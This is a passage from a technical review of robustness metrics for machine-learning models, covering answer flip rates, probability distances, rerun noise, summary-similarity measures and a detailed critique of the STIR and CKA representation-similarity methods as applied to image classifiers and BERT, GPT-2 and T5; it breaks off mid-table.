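Mutual information, which some testers use as a stability score, fails in the opposite direction on the constant classifier. It measures how well the answers before the edit predict the answers after it, and higher values are meant to indicate greater stability. Because the constant classifier's answers never vary, there is nothing to predict, and it scores zero, the same as a model whose answers before and after the edit are unrelated.

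### Why gains and losses often cancel

Many answers can flip between right and wrong while accuracy barely changes. In *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024) studied compressed models, which store their weights less precisely to save memory, so the disturbance was inside the model and the text stayed the same. Six compression methods changed accuracy by no more than about 2 points across seven tasks, while up to 13.6% of answers changed between right and wrong. They explain why flips from right to wrong and from wrong to right can nearly balance. This balance may seem unlikely because a model that is usually right has more right answers to lose than wrong ones to correct, and on a four-option question a changed wrong answer can become either of two other wrong options.

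Their explanation is based on the margin, the gap in probability between a model's best and second-best options. A small disturbance can swap the two options only if the margin is small, and margins tend to be smaller when the model is wrong. For Llama 2 70B on MMLU, the average margin was 0.758 for right answers and 0.434 for wrong ones. One method of compressing the model to 4 bits changed 5.0% of its right answers and 13.2% of its wrong ones. The model had fewer wrong answers than right ones, and the wrong answers that changed became right somewhat more often than the one time in three expected by chance.

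The same reasoning should hold for edits that act like random noise, as typos probably do. It is less likely to hold for an added sentence that argues for a particular wrong answer, since that pushes the answers to every question in the same direction.

Dutta and colleagues count only b + c as flips. They leave out changes between wrong answers (w), partly because users may not care about them. Including w would have raised their figures by 19% to 43%, depending on the multiple-choice benchmark, so their numbers aren't directly comparable with flip rates that include it.

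### Distances between output probabilities

A flip rate does not count a drop from 95% to 85% confidence in the same answer. Several distances can measure such shifts when the tester has access to the probabilities. Here, P(k) denotes the probability of option k before the edit, and Q(k) denotes its probability afterwards.

- Total variation is ½ Σ |P(k) − Q(k)|, the amount of probability that moves from some options to others.
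- Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is Σ P(k) log(P(k) ÷ Q(k)). It has no upper limit, and swapping P and Q changes its value.
- Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD) first takes the average of P and Q, then averages the KL divergence of P from it and that of Q from it. With logarithms to base 2, it lies between 0 and 1.

All three are zero when the probabilities don't change. The table shows their values for a classifier with two labels. The last row is for the TCAB review in which "amateurish" became "amateirish".

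| Probability of the original answer | Flip | Total variation | KL (natural log) | JSD (base 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 → 0.85 | no | 0.10 | 0.051 | 0.021 |
| 0.52 → 0.48 | yes | 0.04 | 0.003 | 0.001 |
| 0.637 → 0.179 | yes | 0.46 | 0.51 | 0.16 |

The model in the first row moved further than the one in the second, but only the second changed its answer.

Felicio (2026), in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, proves that if the top answer changes, the total variation must be at least half the original margin. For the new answer to overtake the old one, the old answer's loss in probability and the new answer's gain must together cover the margin, and neither can be larger than the total variation. At 95% confidence on a two-label task, the margin is 0.90, so a flip requires moving at least 0.45 of the probability. At 52% confidence, the minimum is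 only 0.02.

This leads to an upper limit on the flip rate. For any cut-off h,

flip rate ≤ (share of questions with a margin below h) + 2 × (average total variation) ÷ h.

If 10% of questions have margins below 0.2 and the average total variation is 0.01, the flip rate is at most 0.10 + 0.10 = 20%. Felicio proved the bound for a model before and after compression, but the proof uses only two sets of probabilities, so it also applies to one model given two texts.

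The limit is loose in practice. Felicio compared 802 compressed or otherwise altered copies of 19 models with the originals, counting a flip whenever the most probable next token changed. The copies' flip rates were typically only 16% of the limit. They were close to the average total variation, with a median ratio of flip rate to total variation of 1.05. KL divergence tracked flip rates less well across settings. Among pairs of copies from different models and text collections whose flip rates differed by at least 10%, the copy with more flips had the smaller KL divergence in 11% of pairs and the smaller total variation in 1%. The text never changed in these experiments, so it remains to be shown that the ratio stays close to 1 for typos or paraphrases.

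Distances can reveal systematic shifts that barely affect the number of flips. Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Compared to What?*, asked Qwen3 32B whether short biographies described a professor or a nurse, then swapped the gendered words. The swap changed only 0.7 percentage points more answers than a paraphrase of similar size. Yet making a biography female lowered the log-odds of "professor" by about 0.5. This shift rarely changed the answer because the log-odds varied widely between biographies, with a standard deviation of roughly 15 to 20. A tester looking for bias would want to know about the shift, but would hardly notice it from the final answers alone. The main practical obstacle to measuring distances is that testers can't get the probabilities from many commercial models, including Claude.

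Neither flips nor distances measure a perturbation's effect on accuracy. In Felicio's tests on school mathematics problems, two ways of removing weights from Gemma 3 4B changed nearly the same share of next tokens at the same KL divergence, but one lowered accuracy by 33.3 points and the other raised it by 4.8. The equations for b, c and w allow this because they concern changes in final answers. A written solution contains many tokens, and changing one of them may make the final answer wrong or have no effect on it.

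### Flips without any edit

Language models often choose each token at random according to its probability, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. The same prompt can therefore get different answers on different runs. If a model answers "yes" with probability p and "no" otherwise, two runs disagree with probability 2p(1 − p), which is 18% for p = 0.9. For this model, an 18% flip rate after an edit to the prompt would not be evidence that the edit had any effect.

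Such noise could cause most of Model B's flips in the worked example. Suppose the model has settled answers to 640 questions, 620 of them right, and its answers to the other 360 are effectively coin tosses. It will get about 800 right. Running the original questions again will change about 180 answers, 90 in each direction, for a flip rate of 18% and no expected drop in accuracy. If the edit then makes 20 of the settled right answers wrong, the result is b = 110 and c = 90, as in the table. The edit accounts for only 2 points of the 20% flip rate.

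For this reason, the tester has to measure rerun noise first. *A Practical Guide for Evaluating LLMs and LLM-Reliant Systems* (2025) recommends running the evaluation about ten times on fixed inputs and treating a later change as real only if it falls outside the range of those results. A majority vote over several runs also reduces the noise. If a single run answers "yes" with probability p = 0.9, the majority of three runs is "yes" 97.2% of the time, and two such votes disagree in 5.4% of cases, compared with 18% for two single runs.

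Subtracting only the original's rerun flip rate can be misleading, however. Suppose an edit raises the probability of "yes" from 0.7 to 0.9. Two runs of the original disagree 42% of the time, while a run of the original and a run of the edited version disagree only 34% of the time. Subtraction gives −8 points even though the edit changed the model's behaviour, because the edit also made the answers less random. The solution is to rerun the edited version as well and subtract the average of the two rerun rates. Two runs of the edited version disagree 18% of the time, so the average is 30% and the excess is 4 points. For yes-or-no questions, this excess always equals (p − q)², where p and q are the probabilities of "yes" before and after the edit, so it can't be negative. For modest shifts it is small, and detecting it takes many runs.

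Yang and colleagues avoid the subtraction by testing whether the answers before and after an edit could have come from the same distribution. They used 100 patient descriptions, three yes-or-no questions about treatment and two Llama 3.1 models. For each question they drew ten answers to the original prompt and ten to the edited one, at a temperature of 0.7, and computed the JSD between the two sets. They then pooled the 20 answers, split them at random into two new sets of ten and recomputed the JSD, repeating this 10,000 times to see how large a difference chance alone would produce. Of 24 combinations of edit, question and model, 14 showed more change than reruns could explain.

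On one of the three questions, swapping the patient's gender produced almost the same JSD in both models, about 0.02. Only the 70-billion-parameter model's result was statistically significant, because that model's answers varied less than half as much between reruns as the 8-billion-parameter model's. The same amount of change can therefore be evidence of an effect in one model and ordinary noise in another.

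An effect larger than rerun noise shows that an edit changed the model's answers, but the edit's meaning may not be the cause. Yang and colleagues found that swapping a patient's gender changed 14.9% of DeepSeek-R1's answers to 919 medical exam questions, while paraphrasing one sentence changed 14.1%. In the tests with the Llama models, 12 of the 14 effects that exceeded rerun noise could not be distinguished from the effects of paraphrases that altered a similar share of the tokens. Matching the size of the edit matters because larger edits cause more flips. As the share of tokens changed by paraphrasing rose from 5% to 60%, the smaller model's flip rate on one question rose from 6% to 14%.

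This comparison with paraphrases is essential for a claim about sensitivity to gender or race, but it matters less for a test of robustness to typos, where any sensitivity to harmless changes counts against the model.

Random variation between reruns also lowers output consistency, and the effect grows with the number of versions. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues' 24 versions use temperatures of 0.2 and 0.6, both of which allow random choices. If a model departs from its usual answer in 1% of runs, all 24 answers agree only about 79% of the time, even if the edits have no effect.

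Always choosing the most probable token removes sampling noise, but some answers may still depend on tiny differences in probability. In Felicio's models, rounding produced exact ties between the top two tokens in about 1% of steps for the typical combination of model and text, and even a tiny perturbation can break such a tie.

### Generated text

Two summaries of the same article rarely match word for word, so a flip rate based on exact matches would be close to 100% for almost any model. Testers instead measure how similar the two outputs are.

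Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Prompt Perturbations Break Generation?*, use two such measures on summaries of news and medical articles. The first, BERTScore, uses a separate language model to compute a vector for each token in both texts, matches each token with the most similar one in the other text, and averages the similarities. Li and colleagues call it Self-BERTScore because both texts come from the model under test, and they report 1 minus the score, so that 0 means no change. The vectors come from the scoring model, so BERTScore doesn't directly measure the tested model's internal representations, only its outputs.

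The other measure is the edit rate, which is the number of words that must be inserted, deleted or replaced to turn one output into the other, divided by the length of the text. It can be higher for a harmless rewording than for a change that reverses the meaning. For example, the original output might be "The drug cut deaths by 12% in patients over 65". If the edited prompt yields "The drug raised deaths by 12% in patients over 65", the finding is reversed, but only one word in ten has changed, so the edit rate is 0.1. If it yields "Among patients over 65, deaths fell 12% with the drug", the finding is the same, but the edit rate is 0.9.

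BERTScore should penalize the rewording less, because it ignores word order when matching and gives credit for similar words. It can still miss the reversal, because nine of the ten words are identical, "cut" and "raised" occur in similar contexts, and the average gives the one crucial word no special weight. Li and colleagues' main objection to measures that compare whole outputs is that a summary can stay similar overall while a name, a number or the conclusion changes.

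Neither measure compares the output with a correct answer. Like the constant classifier, a model that wrote the same paragraph about every article would look perfectly stable, with a Self-BERTScore of 1 and an edit rate of 0. Li and colleagues therefore also report the performance drop rate for ROUGE-L, which scores an output by the longest sequence of words it shares, in the same order, with a human-written summary. They combine the three measures into a single risk score, with 80% of the weight on Self-BERTScore and 10% on each of the others. The model that always writes the same paragraph would still get a risk score of zero, the best possible.

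Their results include the same kind of cancellation as models A and B. They trained BART, a small summarisation model, with an existing robustness method, SMART, and tested it on news articles. Paraphrasing the articles lowered its ROUGE-L by only 1.8%, but its summaries had an edit rate of 0.88 and a Self-BERTScore of 0.58. The new summaries shared few words with the old ones, but both overlapped with the human-written summaries to about the same extent. ROUGE-L can't show whether the new versions were equally good or had different faults.

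Gains and losses also appear to cancel in one of the study's headline figures. Li and colleagues report that their own training method, S²R², has an average drop rate of 0.0012 on the same articles, 81% lower than SMART's. The three changes behind that average have sizes of 0.0006, 0.0015 and 0.0057, which average 0.0026. The published figure fits if the two smaller changes were gains that offset part of the loss. Averaging the sizes for both methods instead gives a reduction of about 60%.

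On medical articles, the more stable model lost more quality. With typos in the input, a small T5 model trained with S²R² had an edit rate of 0.08, compared with 0.68 for one trained with SMART, but its ROUGE-L fell by 32%, compared with 5% for the SMART model. Li and colleagues suggest that valid rewording may explain part of the loss in ROUGE-L. That is hard to reconcile with an edit rate of 0.08, which allows for little rewording.

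S²R² compares texts in segments, such as clauses between punctuation marks. It represents each segment by the average of its token vectors, matches the segments for the clean and edited inputs, and measures how far each average has moved, giving more weight to larger shifts. A change confined to one clause therefore counts for more than it would in an average over the whole text. Unlike the vectors in BERTScore, these come from the model being trained. The model computes them while processing the same reference summary after each version of the article, so they measure a shift in its representations rather than a difference between two generated summaries. Li and colleagues evaluated the trained models with the whole-output measures, so their experiments don't establish how often a single name, number or conclusion changes in an otherwise stable summary.

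## How STIR compares two models' internal representations

Most of the tests described so far begin with edits that a person considers harmless. In STIR, Nanda and colleagues instead use a neural network, the reference model m₁, to determine which changes to an input should not matter. These are the changes that leave m₁'s representation almost unchanged. The score of the model under test, the target model m₂, depends on how similar its own representations stay under those changes.

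STIR measures shared invariance, or how much a target model's representations stay the same under input changes that don't affect a reference model's representations. It needs no gold labels and doesn't compare the models' answers. Nanda and colleagues developed it on image classifiers, and researchers have since applied it to language models such as BERT and GPT-2.

### Identically represented inputs

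Two inputs are identically represented if the reference model gives them the same vector, so that m₁(x′) = m₁(x). Such pairs exist because a network discards much of the information in its input. An exact match is hard to find in practice, so Nanda and colleagues accept x′ if

‖m₁(x′) − m₁(x)‖ ÷ ‖m₁(x)‖ ≤ δ,

where ‖·‖ is the length of a vector and δ is a small tolerance. To a person, x′ may look nothing like x.

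The whole procedure has six steps.

1. Choose a set of inputs, X. In the main experiments these were 1,000 training images from CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes.
2. For each image x, create a starting image x′ with random pixel values.
3. Compute the distance L(x′) = ‖m₁(x′) − m₁(x)‖ and change every pixel of x′ slightly in the direction that reduces it: x′ ← x′ − α∇L(x′), where α is the step size. Repeat until the reference model represents x′ almost exactly as it represents x. This is gradient descent, and the resulting images form the set X′.
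4. Pass both sets through the target model to get m₂(X) and m₂(X′).
5. Compute how similar these two sets of representations are, using linear CKA (centred kernel alignment).
6. Repeat with new draws, k times in all, and average the results:

STIR(m₂ | m₁, X) = (1/k) Σ CKA(m₂(X), m₂(X′)).

The target model is written before the bar and the reference model after it. The code published by Nanda, Speicher and colleagues (2022) as *Similarity Through Inverted Representations (STIR)* compares the models' penultimate layers, which hold the last representation before the label scores, and returns the score in both directions. Different random starting images lead to different x′, but this has little effect on the scores in practice. Over five runs, the standard deviation of the main scores was between 0.002 and 0.023.

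A worst-case variant changes the third step. It searches for images that look the same to the reference and as different as possible to the target, by minimising

L_adv(x′) = ‖m₁(x′) − m₁(x)‖ − ‖m₂(x′) − m₂(x)‖.

The two versions of STIR differ much as tests with random edits differ from tests with searched edits. Nanda and colleagues write that minimising L_adv keeps the reference's representation of x′ almost unchanged, but the formula alone doesn't guarantee this. Moving the reference's representation by 1 and the target's by 2 also lowers the loss, from 0 to −1, so a tester should separately check how far the reference's representation moved.

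### Linear CKA

Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues proposed CKA for comparing neural networks in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (2019). It takes two sets of representations of the same n inputs.

1. Centre each set by subtracting its average vector from every vector in it.
2. For every pair of inputs i and j, multiply their centred vectors together (the dot product). This gives an n × n table, K for the first set and L for the second, that records which inputs lie in similar directions from the centre.
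3. Compare the tables: CKA = Σ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ ÷ √(Σ Kᵢⱼ² × Σ Lᵢⱼ²), with all sums running over every pair.

The result lies between 0 and 1, and equals 1 when one table is a multiple of the other. CKA stays the same if all the vectors in a set shift by the same amount, rotate together, or grow by the same factor. These properties help when comparing two networks, because the neurons of one have no natural counterparts in the other.

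Researchers usually use CKA by giving two models the same inputs and computing CKA(m₁(X), m₂(X)). Nanda and colleagues give three reasons why this can't measure shared invariance. First, invariance concerns how much one model's representation changes when the input changes, whereas the usual comparison involves two models and unchanged inputs. Second, measuring invariance requires altering the inputs and running the models on them, because two models' representations of a fixed set of photographs don't show how either would represent an altered one. Third, shared invariance has a direction. A model that gives every input the same vector shares all the invariances of any other model, but the other model does not share all of its invariances. Plain CKA can't capture this difference because it gives the same value whichever model comes first.

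### Results on image classifiers

Nanda and colleagues tested ResNet18, a standard image-recognition network with 18 layers. Some copies had ordinary training and others had adversarial training, which searches for pixel changes that increase the model's error on each training image, then trains the model on the altered image. The two models in each pair started from different random weights.

| Reference | Target | STIR | Worst-case STIR | Plain CKA | Same answer on X′ |
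|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary B | Ordinary A | 0.61 | 0.09 | 0.97 | 52% |
| Ordinary A | Ordinary B | 0.56 | 0.06 | 0.97 | 35% |
| Adversarial B | Adversarial A | 0.93 | 0.10 | 0.94 | 89% |
| Adversarial A | Adversarial B | 0.94 | 0.08 | 0.94 | 90% |
| Ordinary | Adversarial | 0.41 | 0.05 | 0.54 | 14% |
| Adversarial | Ordinary | 0.51 | 0.07 | 0.54 | 56% |

Plain CKA is high for both the ordinary pair and the adversarially trained pair, but STIR is higher for the adversarially trained pair. The two ordinary networks represent normal photographs in almost the same way, but many of the changes that leave one network unaffected affect the other. Adversarial training makes both networks in a pair less sensitive to small pixel changes, so a high STIR score is expected for that pair.

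The last column is a check on the measure, giving the share of altered images on which the target and the reference chose the same label. This share should be high when STIR is high, as it is for the adversarially trained pair. The relation is looser at lower scores, where agreement was 35% at a STIR of 0.56 but 56% at 0.51. At 0.41, which may look like moderate shared invariance, agreement was only 14%, close to the 10% expected if a model guessed evenly among ten classes.

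As a second check, Nanda and colleagues searched for images that one model represents as unchanged and the other as very different, and recorded how much the pixels had to change. If two models share many invariances, such images should be harder to find and require larger changes. As predicted, the average change was about 8.6 for the ordinary pair and 16 to 17 for the adversarially trained pair. The mixed pair doesn't fit the prediction, because the comparison with the lowest STIR score, 0.41, required the largest change, 19.3. A likely explanation is that the adversarially trained target resists small pixel changes of every kind, so the size of the change reflects its own stability as well as the invariances it shares with the reference.

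Worst-case STIR was no higher than 0.10 for any pair, even with adversarial training. Nanda and colleagues set this version aside because scores so close to zero don't help to compare models.

They also compared corresponding layers. When networks differed only in their starting weights, those with ordinary training shared fewer invariances in later layers, while those with adversarial training kept high scores throughout. For ordinary networks trained on two different datasets, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, STIR fell almost to zero in the final layers, according to slides by Nanda and colleagues. Scores may be high in early layers because these layers discard little of the image. An x′ with the same representation as x therefore has to resemble it closely, and almost any other network would treat the two alike.

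One intended use of STIR is to check whether an update preserves a model's invariances. Nanda and colleagues trained ResNet18 on 5,000 images, then on 10,000, and so on up to 45,000, and compared each version with the one before. STIR rose in both directions as the training set grew, then levelled off.

### How the score depends on the reference

A comparison of three ResNet18 models shows that STIR is not an absolute robustness score. One model had full adversarial training, with ten search steps per image, one had a weaker form with a single step, and one had ordinary training. Robust accuracy is the share of images that a model still labels correctly after a search alters their pixels, within a fixed distance, to cause an error.

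| Target | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | STIR, full adversarial reference | STIR, weak adversarial reference | STIR, ordinary reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full adversarial | 80.4% | 51.5% | – | 0.86 | 0.41 |
| Weak adversarial | 87.2% | 34.6% | 0.93 | – | 0.34 |
| Ordinary | 95.0% | 0.0% | 0.51 | 0.52 | – |

The model with 51.5% robust accuracy scores 0.41 when the ordinary model is the reference. When the roles are reversed, the ordinary model scores 0.51, although the search made it fail on every image. Treating these two numbers as robustness scores would therefore rank the less robust model higher.

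Nanda and colleagues predicted this pattern. They suggest that an ordinary model has "bad" invariances, meaning it fails to respond to changes that it should. If such a model is the reference, the procedure produces images with exactly those changes, and a better target scores lower because it responds to them. A low score can therefore mean that the target is the better model. Obstinacy in language models is a similar problem, in which a model wrongly keeps its answer after the right answer has changed.

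Comparisons with a single fixed reference make more sense. Within each STIR column of the table, the target with the higher robust accuracy also has the higher score. But each column has only two targets, and with the ordinary reference the gap in scores (0.41 against 0.34) is not large compared with the standard deviations of 0.02 and 0.05.

Even among robust models, STIR scores do not always track similarity in robust accuracy. Nanda and colleagues compared standard adversarial training with TRADES and MART, two alternatives that use different training losses. The three resulting ResNet18 models had similar clean and robust accuracy, but most comparisons between them gave STIR scores of only about 0.5 across the layers. The models trained with TRADES and standard adversarial training scored higher against each other. By contrast, the full and weak adversarial models in the table scored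 0.86 and 0.93 against each other despite a 17-point gap in robust accuracy.

The moderate scores for TRADES and MART depend on the architecture. With VGG16, an older type of image network, the scores were much higher, although those between MART and standard adversarial training were still lower than the rest. The paper gives the setting that balances accuracy against robustness in TRADES and MART as 0.1 in one place and 1.0 in another, so the value used is uncertain.

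### Whether one model can use another's representations

Two models can share invariances and still encode their inputs differently. Suppose both compute a quantity t from an image, but one represents it as t and the other as t³. Any change to the image that does not affect t does not affect either representation, so their invariances are identical. But rescaling or shifting t cannot turn it into t³, and layers built to take one representation as input would process the other incorrectly.

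*Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg, 2025) combines the two questions. In model stitching, a tester connects the early layers of one network (the front model) to the later layers of another (the end model) through a small trainable layer. If the combined network behaves like the end model, the front model's representations count as compatible with it. Ordinary stitching can overstate similarity. In one case, the front model had learned to recognise classes from a single coloured pixel planted in each image, while the end model had learned from normal photographs, yet stitching at the deep layers still gave high similarity.

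Athanasiadis and colleagues instead train the connecting layer on images that the front model represents identically to the originals, and use the end model's response to those images as the correct output. If the end model doesn't share the front model's invariances, it responds differently to the altered images than to the originals. The connecting layer then learns the wrong outputs, and agreement on normal test images drops. With this change, the similarity of the coloured-pixel model fell quickly to chance. Pairs of robust networks scored as more similar than all other combinations, which agrees with the STIR results. But Athanasiadis and colleagues also studied only image classifiers, and they acknowledge that no independent standard exists for how similar two networks are.

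### From representations to answers

A STIR score of 1 does not guarantee identical answers the way identical last representations do, because CKA compares the arrangement of the vectors in each set, not the distance between m₂(x) and m₂(x′). *No Free Efficiency* (2026) likewise notes that high CKA between layers indicates similar geometry, not identical vectors.

A one-dimensional representation is enough to show the consequences. Suppose a model represents three inputs as 1, 2 and 3 and answers "positive" if the number is above 2.5. Its answers are negative, negative and positive. The table shows the effects of several possible changes, including two to models whose initial representations have different values.

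| Before | After | CKA | Answers that flip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 11, 12, 13 | 1 | 2 of 3 |
| 1, 2, 3 | 3, 2, 1 | 1 | 2 of 3 |
| 1, 2, 3 | 1, −8, 3 | 0.03 | 0 of 3 |
| 5.001, 5.002, 5.003 | 5.002, 5.001, 5.002 | 0 | 0 of 3 |
| 5, 5, 5 | 5, 5, 5 | undefined | 0 of 3 |

In the first row, every number rises by 10. Centring turns both the original and shifted numbers into −1, 0, 1, so CKA is 1, but two answers flip, making all three positive. Accuracy falls from 100% to 33% if the gold labels are negative, negative and positive, but rises from 33% to 100% if all three are positive.

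A shared shift like this could easily occur in practice. All the images in X′ started as random noise, which may move their representations in the same direction. Adding the same irrelevant sentence to every text input could have a similar effect.

The second row is a reflection, which also leaves CKA at 1. Ignoring reflections makes sense when CKA compares two different networks, because one may store a feature with the opposite sign. In STIR, however, both sets of representations come from the same model, and the layer that computes its answers has fixed weights, so reversing the representation reverses that layer's input.

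The third and fourth rows have the opposite problem, with low CKA and no flips. In the fourth, no value changes by more than 0.02%. A model that behaved like this would count as invariant as the reference for any tolerance δ above 0.0002, but would score 0 as the target. This is because STIR measures the reference's invariance by relative distance and the target's by CKA, and the two measures can give opposite results.

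The last row is the constant representation. Centring turns every vector into zero, so the formula for CKA becomes 0 ÷ 0. Nanda and colleagues use a constant model as their example of one that shares every other model's invariances, but STIR with linear CKA can't give it a score. *AttnDiff* (2026) proves that if the centred table K changes by a fraction ε of its overall size, CKA is at least 1 − 2ε², so a 10% change leaves it at 0.98 or more. The proof also excludes this case, because it assumes that neither table consists entirely of zeros.

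### Small directions that matter

Published criticisms of CKA mostly concern comparisons between two models or two layers. Some also apply to STIR, because it uses the same formula to compare two sets of representations from the target model.

The criticism that is most serious for STIR comes from Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*. They deleted principal components (the directions along which the representations vary) from BERT's representations, starting with those of least variation, and used CKA to compare the result with the original. Their baseline was the CKA distance between BERT models trained from different random weights. In the last layer, they had to delete 97% of the components before the distance exceeded this baseline. By then, the accuracy of a simple sentiment classifier trained on the representations had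 fallen from 80% to 63%, where guessing gives 50%.

Another measure, orthogonal Procrustes distance, rotates one set of vectors to fit the other as closely as possible and adds up the squared distances that remain. It passed its own baseline when about 85% of the components had been removed and accuracy was 70%. Neither measure gives an early warning, and CKA responded later than Procrustes distance.

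CKA reacts so late because the directions with the largest variation dominate it. *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains* (2024) traces this to a squaring step in the formula. Suppose a representation has two directions and varies three times as much along the first as along the second. If an edit erases the second direction, CKA is still 9 ÷ √(81 + 1) = 0.994, but a model whose answers depend only on that direction now gives the same answer to every input.

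STIR has the same weakness. Its score can stay near 1 even when an edit destroys the part of the target's representation that determines its answers. *Normalized Space Alignment* (2024) repeated the deletion test on ResNet-18 and CIFAR-10, the same architecture and images used in the main STIR experiments. Averaged over the first and last layers, CKA passed the baseline only after 99% of the components were deleted, compared with about 90% for the measure the paper proposes.

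Ding and colleagues also tested whether the distance between two models' representations predicts the difference in their accuracy on unusual data. Among 100 BERT models that differed only in the randomness of their fine-tuning, the rank correlation for CKA was 0.46 on a test of misleading sentence pairs. Among 100 image networks tested on corrupted photographs, it was 0.04, and Procrustes distance did only slightly better, at 0.06. These figures don't apply directly to STIR, since the experiments didn't use identically represented inputs. If anything, the CKA result on photographs supports Nanda and colleagues' view that plain CKA on clean inputs contains little information about robustness.

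### Large shifts that don't matter

CKA can also fall sharply when nothing important has changed. Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, proved what happens when some of the vectors in a set stay in place and the rest move together in one direction. As the distance grows, CKA between the original and the altered set approaches

ρ ÷ (1 − ρ) × (‖mean of the vectors that stay‖² ÷ average squared length of all vectors) × √D.

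Here ρ is the share of vectors that stay, up to one half, and D is the effective number of dimensions, which is usually far smaller than the actual number. The original vectors are centred.

The result also covers a single outlier, because CKA depends only on the position of the two groups relative to each other. For example, the representation of one image out of 1,000 might move very far away while the other 999 representations are identical in both sets. If the outlier's original vector had average length and D is 9, the limit is about 1/999 × 1 × 3 = 0.003.

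Davari and colleagues confirmed this on a network trained on CIFAR-10. They moved the representations of one class in a direction that didn't cross class boundaries. CKA between the original and altered representations dropped to nearly 0, although one linear classifier could still label both with over 90% accuracy. Moving the representation of a single image out of 10,000 had a similar effect, but only when it was moved much farther.

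Both problems can affect STIR. If the search for x′ went badly for one image, and the target represents it as an extreme outlier, that image could lower the score for the whole set. A shift of a whole class could also lower the score without any flips. How often either happens is unknown. Davari and colleagues say that many applications may never encounter the troublesome transformations, and that they don't mean to discredit CKA.

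They also trained networks to produce whatever CKA values they chose. One network's accuracy fell from 85.9% to 85.5% when they made all its layers look alike, and to 85.4% when they made them look as different as possible. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) reports that training language models to have low CKA with one another also left their predictions very similar. A developer could presumably manipulate STIR in the same way, which would matter if a regulator used it to check updates. For models that nobody has deliberately manipulated, these experiments show only that CKA can change a lot with little change in behaviour.

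STIR is meant to detect whether a representation stays the same, so a low score is appropriate when a transformation relabels the representation, even if no information is lost. *Measuring Learned Equivariance* (2026) criticises linear CKA because it can collapse in this case. That criticism applies when the aim is to detect preserved information, so it doesn't apply to STIR.

### Sample size and other similarity measures

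Standard CKA is also biased upward when the number of features is large compared with the number of inputs. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) notes that CKA then approaches 1 even for unrelated random data. For independent random features with equal variance, the expected value is roughly p ÷ (n + p), where p is the number of features and n is the number of inputs. ResNet18 has 512 features in its penultimate layer, so with 1,000 images the expected value would be about 0.34.

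The real floor in the STIR experiments must have been lower, since the worst-case scores were between 0.05 and 0.10. Real features are correlated, which reduces the effective number of dimensions and therefore the bias. But the same formula gives a floor of up to 0.80 for a language model with 4,096 features and 1,000 texts. Anyone who uses STIR on such a model should therefore report the score for unrelated inputs or use the corrected version of CKA, which can range from −1 to 1.

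Using too few inputs may also make the similarity scores unstable. *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024) found that most variants of CKA needed about 10,000 images to give stable scores, ten times as many as Nanda and colleagues used. Those images came from 1,000 classes, however, so a smaller sample may be enough for CIFAR-10, which has only ten.

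Nanda and colleagues' definition of shared invariance leaves the similarity measure open, and they chose linear CKA because it was the accepted standard. Procrustes distance is an obvious alternative, since it was more consistent across the tests by Ding and colleagues. But the survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023) concludes that no measure was best throughout, and *ReSi* (2024), a benchmark for such measures, also tests them against differences in models' predictions. Procrustes distance also ignores rotations and reflections, so the change from 1, 2, 3 to 3, 2, 1 would still go undetected.

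Since STIR compares a model with itself, it doesn't need a measure that aligns two different sets of neurons. A tester could measure changes in the target using the relative distance that defines identically represented inputs, ‖m₂(x′) − m₂(x)‖ ÷ ‖m₂(x)‖. This would detect the shift from 1, 2, 3 to 11, 12, 13 and correctly give a constant, non-zero representation a distance of 0. It would still count a large movement in a harmless direction as a failure, and a small movement across the decision threshold as a success. Comparing the target's answers directly avoids both errors but misses any change in the representation that doesn't change the answer.

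## What STIR and accuracy showed for BERT, GPT-2 and T5

*On Robustness of Finetuned Transformer-based NLP Models* (Neerudu, Oota and colleagues, 2023) applied STIR, which had appeared a year earlier, to BERT, GPT-2 and T5, three language models from 2018 and 2019. It also tested how well the models performed on edited text.

STIR and task scores on edited text were measured in separate experiments. The finetuning experiment used CKA and STIR on unedited text to compare each pretrained model with its finetuned version, which has had further training on the labelled examples of one task. The editing experiment gave the finetuned models altered sentences and scored the models by retained ratio, without comparing representations. Neerudu and colleagues state in their abstract that GPT-2's "representations" are more robust than those of BERT and T5, but that ranking comes from the editing experiment,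 so it is based on task scores and not on STIR.

### How finetuning changed the layers

Neerudu and colleagues averaged each sentence's token vectors into one vector of 768 numbers, at the model's input and after each of its 12 layers (for T5, the layers of the encoder, the half that reads the text). At each of these 13 points, they computed CKA between the pretrained and finetuned models.

In most cases, similarity fell slowly over the early layers and faster over later ones. GPT-2's last layers changed more than BERT's, but fewer of its layers changed, and its CKA values were mostly higher. T5 changed the most. The result for later layers agrees with *Fine-Tuned Transformers Show Clusters of Similar Representations Across Layers* (2021), which used CKA on ALBERT, a compact relative of BERT. After finetuning, ALBERT's later layers were highly dissimilar to every layer of the original model.

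BERT and GPT-2 had their highest CKA values on RTE and WNLI, and Neerudu and colleagues conclude that finetuning affected the models least on these two tasks. This is plausible, because they have the smallest training sets in the study. But WNLI also has only 146 test sentences, and CKA has a large upward bias with so few. Unrelated data could score up to about 0.84, so the WNLI values are hard to compare with those from tasks with thousands of sentences.

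Neerudu and colleagues also trained a linear classifier on each layer's representations. Where CKA was lower, the classifier's accuracy differed more between the pretrained and finetuned models. This connects the representations with the correctness of the added classifier's answers, but not of the model's own. For BERT and GPT-2, the classifier used a single token's vector, whereas CKA used the average over all tokens.

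### STIR without gradient search

The original STIR procedure gradually changes pixels to produce x′, an input that the reference model should represent like x. Words can't be changed gradually, since there is no word halfway between "good" and "fine", so Neerudu and colleagues searched the dataset for an existing sentence to use as x′. They drew half of the test sentences (5,000 for one large task) 20 times and averaged the results.

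They describe the calculation in three places, and the descriptions don't match.

| Place | Choice of x′ for a sentence x | What CKA compares |
|---|---|---|
| Main text | apparently the sentence closest to x in the reference model | the finetuned model's representations with the pretrained model's |
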